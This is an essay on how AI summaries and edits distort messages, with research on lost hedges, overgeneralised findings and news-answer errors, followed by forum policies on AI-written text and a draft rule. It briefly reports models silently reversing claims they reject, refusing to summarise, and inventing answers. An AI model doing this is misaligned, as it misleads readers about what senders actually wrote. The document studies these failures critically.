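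The objection is right about unrevised drafts, but writers can revise and still keep a doubt or an odd word. They often find the accurate word on the third attempt, and revising also helps them notice digressions that have nothing to do with the request. Hollandbeck, who finds it "emotionally painful" to discover a typo in print, could edit Tom's message to his own standard without changing the part about the dentist. He thinks people who plant errors are lowering their standards to prove that they have some, but the case for keeping Tom's doubt doesn't require planting errors.

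How much to keep also depends on the reader. If Tom had to send Helen a summary of the same meeting, he would correct every word, give the date once and leave out the dentist. He could still keep the doubt by asking, "Are you sure you don't want us to check February too?"

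## Summarising what someone else wrote

Even if Tom includes a doubt in his message to Helen, he can't stop her from summarising it with a model that leaves the doubt out. When a model edits Tom's draft, he can catch its mistakes because he knows what he meant, but a summary usually goes to someone who hasn't read the original and can't tell what is missing.

The risk depends partly on who asked for the summary. If Tom asks a chatbot for the gist of Priya's email, he knows he is reading a summary and can open the email. If Priya puts a summary at the top of a long report, she can check it against the report before anyone else sees it. But when a phone or a search engine shows people a summary they didn't request, the writer hasn't approved it, and the reader may mistake it for the writer's words.

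### Whether the sender or the reader should use the model

The blogger noonker argues that if only one side of a conversation uses a model, it should be the recipient. When the sender uses one, the message loses its humour and personality for everybody. Recipients who prefer standardised prose can have it without imposing it on anyone else, and those reading in a second language may need the help.

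The recipient can also go back to the original. If Priya had sent Tom her own note and his model's summary had left out her child's illness, he could still have read about it in the note.

Noonker's example shows a weakness in this arrangement. An email with the subject "coffee crimes" reads only "you know what you did please fix". The recipient's model generates an explanation that colleagues have not been refilling the coffee pot, and a formal version that adds that the pot was empty on "several mornings". Neither detail is in the email. The guess is plausible, but the complaint could equally have been about a dirty mug. People are most likely to ask for an explanation when a message puzzles them, which is also when they are least able to tell if the explanation is wrong.

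Many people don't go back to the original either. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Opening an email takes less effort than checking a website, but a summary that leaves out an instruction gives Tom no reason to open the email.

### One article, a hundred steps

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had a model play the telephone game, in which each player passes on what the last one said. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city renovating three libraries, gave it to Gemini 3.0 Flash, and told the model to share "the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". A fresh copy of the model received only the resulting text and the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. A final step prepared the text for a human reader.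 They ran the chain 100 times.

Of the 26 facts they tracked, an average of 8.8 survived, and the text shrank to about 50 words. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, and the final step restored almost nothing. Some kinds of information lasted much better than others:

| Information | Example | Survived 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Riverside | 100% |
| Organisation | City Council | 50% |
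| Money and quantities | $4.7 million | More than 50% |
| Dates | September 2026 | 35% |
| Vote count | 6–3 | 30% |
| People's names | Robert Tran | 25–50% |
| Percentages, quotations, durations, claims and hedges | "Likely to increase" | Less than 25% |

The model mainly lost what people had said and how sure they were. It kept the price of the project longer than most of the people's names, so it was not simply keeping names and dropping numbers.

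People usually put a message through one or two models, as in the round trip, rather than 100, so the early losses matter most. Ghafouri and Ferrara report that half of the claims and hedges disappeared after one step, and half of the percentages, quotations and durations within three. The article contained five claims and hedges, so a single summary lost at least two or three of them on average. It also contained seven percentages, quotations and durations, so at least six of the 26 facts were gone by the third step. The full loss was probably larger, because this count leaves out the kinds of information that disappeared more slowly.

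These figures come from one article and one model, which was instructed to be selective. Someone who wanted only the important parts of a story about libraries might also leave out a councillor's name.

Some of the changes added or altered information, although the researchers describe the process as deleting information without replacing it. The version they later showed to readers said that the project began in "January 2024", but the original gave no year. It also included a warning of "potential budget overruns of up to 40%". In the original, a councillor who opposed the library plan had pointed out that a parks project went 40% over budget in 2019. The relayed version turned his comparison into a forecast and left out his name.

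### Doubt, disagreement and emotion

In four further studies, Ghafouri and Ferrara used the same method on other kinds of text. For the first, they wrote ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absurdly confident. The versions initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness, and after 100 steps they all scored close to 4.4. That improved the version that called weight loss a "biological certainty", but a writer with good reason to be tentative would have lost some of that caution.

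Another text gave three views on how organisations should handle personal data. A keyword check suggested that the model kept an average of 0.91 views out of three. The share of texts that acknowledged a trade-off fell from 100% to 59%. The model often listed considerations to balance instead of describing people who disagreed.

The researchers also relayed arguments about new housing and about controversial speakers at universities. When a text contained four arguments, the more persuasive ones kept 25% of their key phrases and the less persuasive ones kept 14%. The model did not consistently favour either side. The less persuasive arguments survived much better when the researchers sent them alone, so a valid but minor point is most at risk in a summary of a long debate.

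The last study used social media posts about leaving a job and moving to Seattle. The most excited posts lost about three points of emotional intensity on a seven-point scale. When the researchers varied the emotion, anxiety, anger and joy each remained dominant in at least 89% of texts after 100 steps, but hope remained dominant in only 32% and disgust in 4%.

When the model then prepared the posts for a human reader, the share of anxious posts that still sounded mainly anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and the share of angry posts that still sounded mainly angry fell from 94% to 59%. Most of the others now sounded hopeful. The model had already relayed these posts 100 times, so a fresh message might keep more of its original emotion, but the result is still a reason to read a worried friend's message in full.

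### How readers judged the relayed texts

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each of the five subjects. Participants read either the original texts or versions that had gone through all 100 steps and the final one.

| Text | What readers were rating or answering | Original | Relayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library article | Questions about the facts | 81% correct | 42% correct |
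| Tentative sweetener text | Credibility, from 1 to 7 | 3.78 | 4.42 |
| Confident sweetener text | Credibility, from 1 to 7 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Views on personal data | Fairness to several perspectives, from 1 to 7 | 5.90 | 4.85 |
| Campus speaker | Fairness to both sides, from 1 to 7 | 6.46 | 4.46 |
| Calm job post | Genuineness, from 1 to 7 | 5.25 | 3.72 |
| Excited job post | Genuineness, from 1 to 7 | 6.02 | 4.74 |

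The researchers conclude that readers find relayed text more credible but learn less from it. That combination would be dangerous, but they measured credibility on the sweetener texts and recall on the library article, so they didn't show both effects in the same text. The original sweetener texts were also deliberately strange. One described sweeteners as "vague alternatives to sugar" and the other described their effect on calories as an "irrefutable fact", so readers had good reason to find a plainer version more credible.

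Recall fell mainly because the relayed article left out two of the four facts that readers were asked about, the number of new jobs and the councillor who had criticised the timeline. Only 2% and 1% of its readers answered those questions correctly, compared with 78% and 88% for the two facts that it still contained. They also seem to have noticed the gap, because they were less likely to feel that they had enough information (2.86 out of 7, compared with 3.49).

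The calm job post gave 15 March as its author's last day at the old company. The relayed version called the author "a user", made 15 March the start date of the new job, and added a search for housing near a railway line. Readers understandably found it less genuine.

### What one summary does to a research finding

A single summary can also make a finding sound broader than it was. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from science and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles. The study checked for three changes: describing a result as true of a whole category instead of the people studied, moving it from the past tense to the present, and turning it into a recommendation.

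One abstract concluded that the drug dulaglutide, taken weekly at one of two specified doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period.

For 100 medical abstracts, this table gives how many more summaries than abstracts contained a broad conclusion. If 20 abstracts and 65 summaries contained one, the increase is 45.

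| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Three of these four models did worse when asked to be accurate. When models summarised full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high as in summaries experts wrote for doctors. The human summaries might have compared less well if they had come from a press office seeking publicity.

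In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch recommends taking the results "with a grain of salt" and points to the study's very specific definition of overgeneralisation. A summary counts as broader if it changes the abstract's statement that coffee "did not" increase a type of irregular heartbeat to "does not". Few readers would form a false belief because of that change. Turning a finding into advice is more serious, but GPT-4 Turbo did so for only 5 of 200 abstracts when given the plain request, and did the reverse for 7. The percentages therefore measure how often the wording became broader, not how often it would mislead someone.

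A faithful summary can still mislead because of how its source is written. In some fields, a model interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion, according to *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026). *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople, scientists and models interpret unqualified scientific claims differently, so readers may disagree about how broadly a short sentence applies.

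### Newer models and older faults

Tests of newer models suggest that they handle figures well but still add and change claims. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), annotators rated summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 1 (a clear fault) to 3 (fully faithful). The average was 2.73 for statistics but only 1.55 for avoiding claims that the trial record didn't support, the lowest of the six scores. The annotators rated only 51 pairs. In the library article, by contrast, most of the faults were missing information.

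*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. The material included very long documents, science news and European law in 24 languages. Readers who didn't know which summaries were human ranked them above a given model's 66% to 90% of the time. They found the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source, but those by GPT and Claude more coherent. The models also followed the order of the source more closely and condensed the text less.

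These results explain how someone can like a summary that leaves out what they needed. But few people have a skilled human to summarise their email instead of a model. Tom's realistic alternatives are to read all his email, skim it or ignore some of it.

A model can also change a claim because it conflicts with what the model learned in training. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) prepared 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair had the same structure, but one made a claim that models generally accept and the other a conflicting claim. The researchers asked models to summarise each document, whether or not its claim was true. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully reported 99% of the claims it accepted and 66.7% of those it did not. The researchers counted summaries that reported the claim and added a clearly separate disclaimer as faithful.

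Some failures were more dangerous than others. When documents contained health misinformation, false science or social prejudice, Claude refused to summarise 46.6% of them, so readers at least know to look at the original. It silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%. One version of Tulu-3, an open research model, did so in 46.9%, up from 6.2% before it was trained on examples of preferred and rejected answers. Zahraei and colleagues suggest this may be because the training treats a faithful summary of an unwelcome claim as a bad answer.

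A summary that corrects a mistake without saying so can do harm, even when the correction is right. If a colleague writes that a faulty machine is safe and the summary says it is dangerous, the reader won't learn about the colleague's misunderstanding and can't deal with it.

### News answers

Answering a question about the news is harder for an assistant than summarising a given article, because the assistant also has to find the sources. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested assistants on this task in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Broadcasters from 18 countries, 22 in all, assessed answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

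The EBU-BBC report found at least one significant issue of any kind in 45% of AI-generated answers. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy errors 20%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. Journalism.co.uk gave the main results under the headline *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, but a missing or wrong source doesn't make an answer false. It still matters because it stops readers from checking the answer.

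This second round of tests followed a smaller one by the BBC. Comparing only the BBC's results from each round, the EBU and BBC found that the share of answers with a significant issue had fallen from 51% to 37%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results in July 2026. The assistants have changed a great deal since the tests, so the figures are a poor guide to how often today's versions go wrong.

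More people now depend on such answers. Advanced Television reports that 10% of people in an international survey use chatbots for news. In Britain, one in five people use AI to access news, according to a survey by the communications regulator Ofcom, reported by Ponsford (2026) in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*. Correct facts may not be enough for these readers. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, which can make a conspiracy theory seem more respectable.

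### Summaries nobody requested

In December 2024, some iPhone users saw a false headline saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. A feature that condensed several notifications into one had generated the headline and displayed it under the BBC's name, although the BBC had never published it. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

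The BBC could not have prevented the error by writing more carefully. Its readers had no particular reason to doubt a headline with the BBC's name on it, and being able to open the original does little to protect people who think they are already reading it.

In June 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, planned to test machine-generated summaries, labelled as unverified, at the top of some articles on the mobile site. Volunteer editors objected that this would put unchecked text above articles they had spent years checking, and that the articles already begin with a summary that people can edit. The foundation paused the trial. The editors had found out before most readers saw the summaries, and they had enough influence to stop the trial, unlike most people whose emails or web pages are summarised.

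Search engines also put summaries above other people's pages. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above the search results did worse. The chatbots' results therefore don't show that summaries that appear automatically are reliable.

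### Why people use them anyway

The main reason to use summaries is that people receive more than they can read. Suppose Tom gets forty emails a day, averaging 150 words each. At 250 words a minute, he needs 24 minutes to read them all, while forty 25-word summaries take 4 minutes, saving him 20 minutes a day. If he loses an hour whenever he misses an instruction, summaries still save him time overall as long as this happens less than once every three days, or once in 120 emails. He can make missing one less likely by also reading the five most important emails in full, which takes 3 minutes.

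Summaries also help people who would get little from the original. Someone who reads English slowly may understand a short, plain version of a tenancy agreement but miss the main point of the full one. Peters and Chin-Yee, though critical, recognise that models could help the public understand science. Such a summary is better judged against what these readers would have understood from the original than against a perfect reading, though a tenant should still check the rent and notice period in the full agreement.

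Organisations may have a less admirable reason. Robin Hanson points out in a post on Overcoming Bias that lawyers and publicists now check only an organisation's more important messages for legal risks, accidental promises and anything that might give offence, because review is expensive. If models make it cheap, even routine messages could be reviewed. Hanson thinks this review would lose much of its purpose if senders couldn't also deny the interpretations that recipients' models produce.

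That suits the organisation better than the customer. If the customer's AI summary of a company's email includes a refund promise that isn't in the email, the customer can't rely on it. Anyone in a dispute should quote the email itself.

### Letting the recipient ask questions

Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu (2025), in *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication*, propose an alternative to the round trip. Their system, called LAAC (short for "LLM as a Communicator"), divides the work between three agents, each a model with its own instructions:

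1. An interview agent asks the sender what they want to communicate.
2. An extraction agent turns the interview into structured notes, which the sender can review and correct.
3. A query agent answers the recipient's questions using only those notes.

Priya could explain the situation once, and Tom could ask, "Can I send the client the March figures?" He would get the instruction missing from his summary, but only if he thought to ask.

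The researchers built a version for academic papers, using Claude for all three agents, and tried it on five published computer science papers. The notes captured 85 to 90% of the meaning of abstracts and main contributions, but only 60 to 70% of detailed methods and statistics. For example, an accuracy of "94.3%" might become "high accuracy". When they processed the same interview ten times, one limitation appeared in the notes only seven times.

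They then asked the query agent 50 questions. It answered 82% of the straightforward ones accurately. When the notes didn't contain the answer, it made one up 31% of the time. There were three types of question, so if they were evenly split, that is only about five invented answers, and the rate could be quite different in a larger set. Rafi and colleagues call the results preliminary and consider the 31% rate unacceptable for a trusted intermediary.

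An invented answer could do more damage than an omission. If Tom asked whether anyone had checked the March figures, and the AI confidently said "yes" when Priya had never mentioned it, the figures would go straight to the client. The sender wouldn't catch this by reviewing the notes, because the mistake happens later, when the recipient asks. The proposal makes most sense for a long document whose readers want different things from it. It would replace Priya's 25-word message with an interview, a set of notes and a conversation.

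### Checks for a reader who relies on a summary

- Ask for specific things. Tom could write: "List every request, deadline and amount, and anything the writer isn't sure about. Quote the sentence for each." He can then search the email for the quotations. A general request for accuracy may not help, as it made most of the models in the table above worse.
- Open the original before acting on a message, answering it or passing it on. The same goes for anything that involves money, health or a legal obligation.
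- Don't assume that something is absent from the original because the summary doesn't mention it. "She didn't say when" may mean only that the model left it out.
- Find out who made each claim. A warning from an opponent of a project and a forecast by its accountant deserve different amounts of trust, and a summary can make them look the same.
- For a research finding, look up who took part, for how long, and what the researchers compared. Read the discussion as well as the abstract.
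- Go back to the original if a shorter version is needed. Summarising a summary gives the model another chance to drop a doubt or change a date.
- Read personal messages in full. A friend who has written three anxious paragraphs probably wants the reader to know more than the date of the operation.

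## Setting a rule for a forum, workplace or class

Two people who know each other can agree on how much AI help they will accept in each other's email. Thousands of strangers on a forum can't make that agreement pair by pair, so somebody has to set a rule for all of them, including those who never want to read AI-written text and those who find it hard to write English without AI.

### Four rules

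In March 2026, Hacker News added a line to its guidelines: "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments." The stated reason is that the site is for conversation between humans. The thread *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, in which usefulposter linked to the new line, had 1,582 comments within about a day.

Part of the rule already existed, but it wasn't on the guidelines page. In December 2025, embedding-shape's post *Should "I asked $AI, and it said" replies be forbidden* asked about people who paste a chatbot's answer into a discussion. Another user, tptacek, replied that the moderators already disallowed generated comments. He compared the guidelines to a constitution and the moderators' comments to the court decisions that interpret it. He argued that people are more likely to read a short page and have less wording to quibble over.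 But embedding-shape thought it unfair that users might discover a rule only by breaking it. The March version put the rule on the guidelines page and extended it to AI editing.

LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, first tried a rule in 2025 that let members write with a model if they added significant value, checked every claim and vouched for the result. The forum suggested spending at least one minute per 50 words. Members also had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later admitted that this last condition amounted to a ban, which they had enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones.

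Since March 2026, LessWrong has required text that a model wrote or substantially revised to go in a block that names the model, even if a person edited it afterwards. Light edits, research help and code need no label. Software scores each post and automatically rejects those that look too much like unlabelled AI text. The policy's only guidance on what counts as "substantially" is "We'll know it when we see it." A moderator explained in the comments that text needs a label if a model rewrote several sentences in a row, but not if it changed a few separate ones.

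Wikipedia's volunteers accepted their rule on AI writing on 20 March 2026, after AI-related reports began to overwhelm editors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits editors from using a model to generate or rewrite an article, but lets them use one to translate or to suggest "refinements" to their own writing. A week later, Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted a narrower version that allowed only "basic copyedits". According to Wikipedia's information page on large language models, basic copyedits include correcting spelling and punctuation or splitting an overly long sentence, while anything that needs real rephrasing counts as rewriting.

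RFD 576, an internal guideline at the computer company Oxide, is the least strict of the four. It advises employees against having a model write their prose but doesn't ban it outright, and it leaves them responsible for whatever they produce.

| | What people may not do | What they may do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | Post generated or AI-edited comments | Use models for anything except the text they post | Moderators, helped by users' flags and downvotes |
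| LessWrong | Post unlabelled text that a model wrote or substantially revised | Make light edits, do research, post labelled blocks | Detection software and moderators |
| Wikipedia | Generate or rewrite articles | Translate, or copyedit their own text, with human review | Volunteer editors and administrators |
| Oxide | Nothing outright, though the company discourages generated prose | Use models to read and edit | Mainly the employees themselves |

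Other groups have chosen milder rules. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, requires authors to disclose AI use and makes low-quality posts less visible, but otherwise lets readers decide what to read. *Policy for LLM (AI) Use*, from the software project web-platform-tests, lets contributors include a model's text in a discussion if they label and collapse it, so that others can follow the conversation without reading it.

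### Why a good text may not be enough

All these groups depend on people giving their attention for free. The EA Forum moderators describe posts that look worth reading but contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. Readers find this out only after reading the post, so downvotes come too late to help the first few.

Checking a text can take far longer than reading it. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林承志, 2026) describes AI-written passages in a Wikipedia article about a beetle species. The passages cited real German and French sources, but both were off topic, and the French one was about a different creature. Someone had to open both to find this out. Wikipedia's information page describes an informal social contract under which editors put enough work into their contributions that others don't have to clean up after them.

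The Oxide guideline adds that readers assume the writer has thought about the text. One LessWrong moderator thinks authors implicitly promise that every sentence in a post is interesting enough to be part of the conversation, whether or not it expresses their own opinion. A member who posts ten model-written sentences that nobody has judged in this way would waste other people's time, even if all ten were true.

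Somebody also has to answer for each claim. A reader who asks why the author is so confident isn't helped by hearing that the author didn't write that sentence and isn't confident. The same goes for reports of experience, since "I was surprised by this result" is false if the model added it and the author wasn't surprised.

Asking authors to promise that they stand behind every word may not be enough. Neel Nanda, a researcher who drafts posts by dictating to a model, suggested a similar statement to LessWrong's moderators. One replied that he didn't trust people to judge this correctly, and that respected members had got it wrong too, though less often than newcomers. Participants in Baumler and colleagues' study similarly misjudged whether their edited drafts sounded like them. The moderator did offer to check a heavily edited post before publication and exempt the author from labelling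 it. That is a reasonable compromise for a few long essays, but nobody could check every comment on Hacker News.

Wikipedia puts the burden of proof on whoever adds the text. Once editors are certain or nearly certain that a model wrote an article, they can propose deleting it without first finding a false statement. This saves volunteers a lot of checking. It also makes a mistake about the article's origin more serious, because an innocent author would then have to defend every sentence.

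### Objections from Hacker News

*Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN*, a comment, argues first that ideas matter more than authorship, and says the rule commits the genetic fallacy, which means judging an argument by its origin instead of its merits. An argument's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, but many good comments on a technical forum are reports, such as "we ran this database for three years and it lost data twice", and those are worthless unless someone did run the database. Readers also have to decide whether to read a comment before they know how good it is. The objection has more force against the ban on AI editing, because a real person may have run the database and asked a model only to fix the grammar.

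The same commenter points out that people already use spellcheckers, a thesaurus or a friend who proofreads, and argues that a special line for AI is therefore arbitrary. Another user, edanm, asked whether getting a synonym from a model would count. The site's moderator, dang, replied to such worries that most of the rules have a large grey area, and that the moderators deliberately resist making them precise and instead apply their spirit with caution.

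That works well for regular users who know how dang thinks, but it is harder on newcomers, and people can break the rule without realising. When dang later looked into individual cases, he usually found that the person had used a grammar checker or similar tool that they didn't think of as AI editing, and that it had left traces of a model in their text. Wikipedia's information page recommends a dedicated grammar checker over a chatbot for proofreading comments, so someone who follows that advice could still get into trouble on dang's site.

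Replying to dang, BeetleB objected to the ban on the grounds that moderators notice AI editing only when it has changed a comment a lot. If 900 people use a model to fix a typo and 100 use it to rewrite everything, the moderators will mostly see the 100 and conclude that AI editing does great damage. BeetleB is right about this bias. The ban also can't do much about the 900, because nobody can tell who they are. Of those, it affects only the people honest enough to obey it, and they were doing the least harm.

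A user called Teever joked about training a model on dang's comments and offering a service called "Dang It" that would rewrite people's comments in his style. Teever was fairly sure that other users would like the rewrites better than the originals. dang hoped this was wrong and guessed that the community would learn to recognise the style. He may be too hopeful, because most people are poor at recognising AI text.

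Accusations also cause trouble. In the December discussion, tptacek described a "pretty big problem" with users accusing others of posting AI text even when spelling errors made it clear that a person had written it. BeetleB wanted a rule against calling other people's comments "AI slop". A good model for one is the site's existing guideline that users who suspect someone of being a paid shill or a foreign agent should email the moderators, who will look at the data, rather than hint at it in public.

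### Who bears the cost

According to dang, Hacker News included AI editing in the ban partly to protect vulnerable users. He had seen many people get abuse for using ChatGPT to fix the English in their comments. He thought disabled users needed protection too, though for different reasons. In 2025, he had already written that the site would be better off with what second-language speakers originally wrote, but that someone new and nervous couldn't know that, and that "people need to be treated gently."

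Some second-language writers agree with him. One user said that colleagues and professors had noticed the AI polish at once and would tolerate mistakes but not generated text. Another had become fluent by using English awkwardly on the internet for years, and warned learners that using a model would deprive them of the same practice.

A commenter in usefulposter's thread who has dyslexia and speaks English as a second language questioned the ban. Another user said their unedited thoughts were too strange for anyone to follow, and that posting them raw would force readers to decipher them. Several people replied that they would much rather read the raw version. That was kind, but they hadn't seen it yet and might have less patience with it than they expected.

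dang's argument shows that it may be wise to write without a model, not that a site should forbid one. If readers are rude to people who use AI for their grammar, moderators can also tell the readers to stop. Still, the risk he describes is real, since most of the blog readers in Dunlop's survey would make no allowance for a second-language writer who used AI.

The order of work matters to many of these writers. *Are the LLM-writing rules here fair to non-native speakers?* objected that LessWrong's 2025 policy assumed people start with a model's text and reword it. People like its author start with their own ideas and draft, then ask a model to check the grammar and phrasing. The 2026 policy explicitly allows a light edit of a human draft, which answers much of this complaint. But the detection software checks only the finished text, so it can't determine whether the person or the model wrote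 the first draft.

People who dictate because they find typing hard face similar difficulties. BeetleB dictates occasionally when health problems arise. LessWrong's moderators decided that a dictated post doesn't need a label if the model only cleans it up lightly, and that a model may suggest moving a section. Suggestions like that could help someone with ADHD who has plenty to say but thinks of the points out of order. Nanda's four example posts all scored 0.0 on the site's detector, despite a lot of AI help.

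Another member used Claude to clean up dictation for two-thirds of a long series and at first noticed nothing wrong. On rereading the texts later, the member found them basically useless and started again by hand, but blamed the dictation's lack of detail more than Claude. This is a reason to reread a cleaned-up text after a few days, though one person's bad experience doesn't justify forbidding dictation to everyone.

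In *[Pitch] Narrowed Any*, a discussion about the Swift programming language, one contributor argued that people who post with a model must check everything for accuracy and needless length, so the model will probably save them no time. The model's value is that it might help them write something they couldn't have written before. A second-language writer who works this way has made the effort that readers expect, which is a good reason to treat them differently from someone who pastes in an answer.

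### Suspicion and detectors

Rules against AI text also affect people who follow them, because somebody has to decide who has broken them. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman ran three online experiments in which participants judged fictional freelance writers. They found some evidence that participants suspected certain demographic groups of using AI more than others. Regardless of the writer's group, participants who suspected AI use thought less of the writing and were less inclined to hire its author. As with the Airbnb hosts, this may partly be because a low opinion of the writing led participants to suspect AI.

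Detection software can be unfair too. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors wrongly classed about 61% of them as AI-generated, but they made very few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors at the time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the error rate fell to about 12%, so second-language writers were less likely to be flagged if they used AI.

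Those detectors are now old, and current ones may make fewer mistakes. But even a much smaller difference between groups adds up over many posts. As an illustration, suppose a forum gets 1,000 posts a week and its detector catches 90% of the generated ones, but wrongly flags 1% of posts by first-language writers and 5% by second-language writers.

| Who wrote the posts | Posts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
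| A model | 100 | 90 |
| First-language writers | 700 | 7 |
| Second-language writers | 200 | 10 |

Of the 107 flagged posts, 84% are AI-generated, but second-language writers wrote 22% of the human posts and received 59% of the wrongful flags. A forum can check for this problem by running its detector on members' posts from before ChatGPT and comparing the error rates for second-language writers and other members.

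A detector's flag is still useful for deciding what to check. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Wiki Education, which runs courses in which students write for Wikipedia, ran a detector on 3,078 articles. It flagged 178, about 6%, which is few enough for people to check the sources by hand. An invented quotation or a source about the wrong subject is a fault whether a person or an AI wrote the sentence, so a reviewer can point it out without guessing which it was.

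Hacker News moderator dang concedes that it is impossible to know for sure whether a comment is generated. He says the moderators have to use imperfect measures because such comments are flooding the site and the community feels strongly about them. That may justify removing a comment, since its author loses only a few minutes' work, but it is a weaker justification for banning someone or failing a student.

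### A draft rule

This rule is for a forum of a few thousand members with several volunteer moderators:

> 1. **Scope.** This rule covers the text of posts and comments. You may use a model for research, planning and code. You are responsible for everything you post.
> 2. **Allowed help.** You may use any tool to correct spelling and grammar, take dictation or suggest changes that you consider one at a time. You don't need to mention it.
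> 3. **Model-written text.** If a model wrote or reworded several sentences in a row, put them in a quotation block and name the model. Explain in your own words why you are posting them. Your post must make sense without the block.
> 4. **Exceptions.** You may post a translation of your own writing if you name the tool and include the original. If a disability makes any part of this rule hard to follow, ask a moderator for another arrangement. You don't have to give a diagnosis.
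> 5. **Evidence.** We won't remove a post or punish anyone based only on writing style or a detector's score. We will ask you how you wrote the post and check its claims and sources. If you suspect someone else of breaking this rule, tell a moderator privately.
> 6. **Appeal.** If you appeal a decision, a moderator who wasn't involved will review it within a week and give reasons. If we were wrong, we will restore the post and correct any public accusation.

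Suppose Ana writes a post in Portuguese about repairing old radios, and a model translates it into English. This would probably break Hacker News's rule, because a model produced the English wording. LessWrong's list of exemptions doesn't mention translation. Under the draft rule, Ana would name the tool and include her Portuguese original, collapsed below the post. Most members won't open it, but anyone who knows Portuguese can check an odd sentence against it, and Ana can correct a mistranslation without having to defend words she didn't write.

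The original is worth including because translation errors can go unnoticed. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes a non-profit that pays people to translate articles with the help of models. Wikipedia's editors found that some of the translations had introduced errors. Wikipedia's translation guideline is now stricter than the draft rule. It requires translators who put a model's raw output in their workspace to tag it immediately for review by someone skilled in both languages. An encyclopedia needs that safeguard, but few forums could find a reviewer who knows both the language and the subject, such as Portuguese and radios.

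Next, Ana writes a comment in English and has a model correct three spelling mistakes. She doesn't have to label it. If the model also rewords half the comment, as models often do when asked only for corrections, clause 3 applies and she should undo the rewording or mark it. Suppose she misses this and another member reports her. A moderator asks how she wrote the comment, and she explains and shows her draft. The moderator can then advise her to ask for a list of mistakes next time. This takes her a few minutes and avoids a public accusation of fraud.

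Finally, Ben asks a model for a 1,200-word post on the history of the transistor and publishes it as his own. If he admits this when a moderator asks, the moderator removes the post and explains clause 3. The moderator would remove it even if Ben had labelled the whole post, because it would contain nothing outside the labelled block. Ben could instead write two paragraphs about a mistake the model made and quote the passage that contains it. This addresses flkiwi's objection in embedding-shape's thread that a ban could catch people who quote a model's answers in a discussion about AI.

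If Ben says he wrote the post himself, the moderator checks its sources. If two of them don't support what the post says, that is reason enough to remove it, whoever wrote it. But if the sources do support it and Ben answers questions about it sensibly, the post stays, even with a high detector score. This means some generated posts will stay up. A forum that can't accept this can require less evidence to remove a post, while still requiring more to ban a member.

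The clause on evidence borrows from Wikipedia's guideline, which warns that some people naturally write like a model and requires more than stylistic signs before anyone imposes sanctions. 林承志 reports that even a very high detector score is not a valid reason for speedy deletion there, and that volunteers advise talking to the editor first. A well-worded guideline doesn't guarantee fair treatment, however. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience on Wikipedia describes being wrongly accused over an article that was mostly their own work. One body summarily dismissed their complaint, and another rejected it without giving a reason. This is only the editor's side, but it explains why the draft rule promises a second moderator, a deadline and reasons.

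A workplace needs to change clauses 3 and 5. Tom has to read Priya's update even if it's labelled, so a label helps him less than it helps a forum reader. His company would do better to require that senders check what they send and can explain every line, as most of the Microsoft employees in Choudhuri and colleagues' study expected. A manager doesn't need to prove that a model wrote a bad update before asking Priya to fix it.

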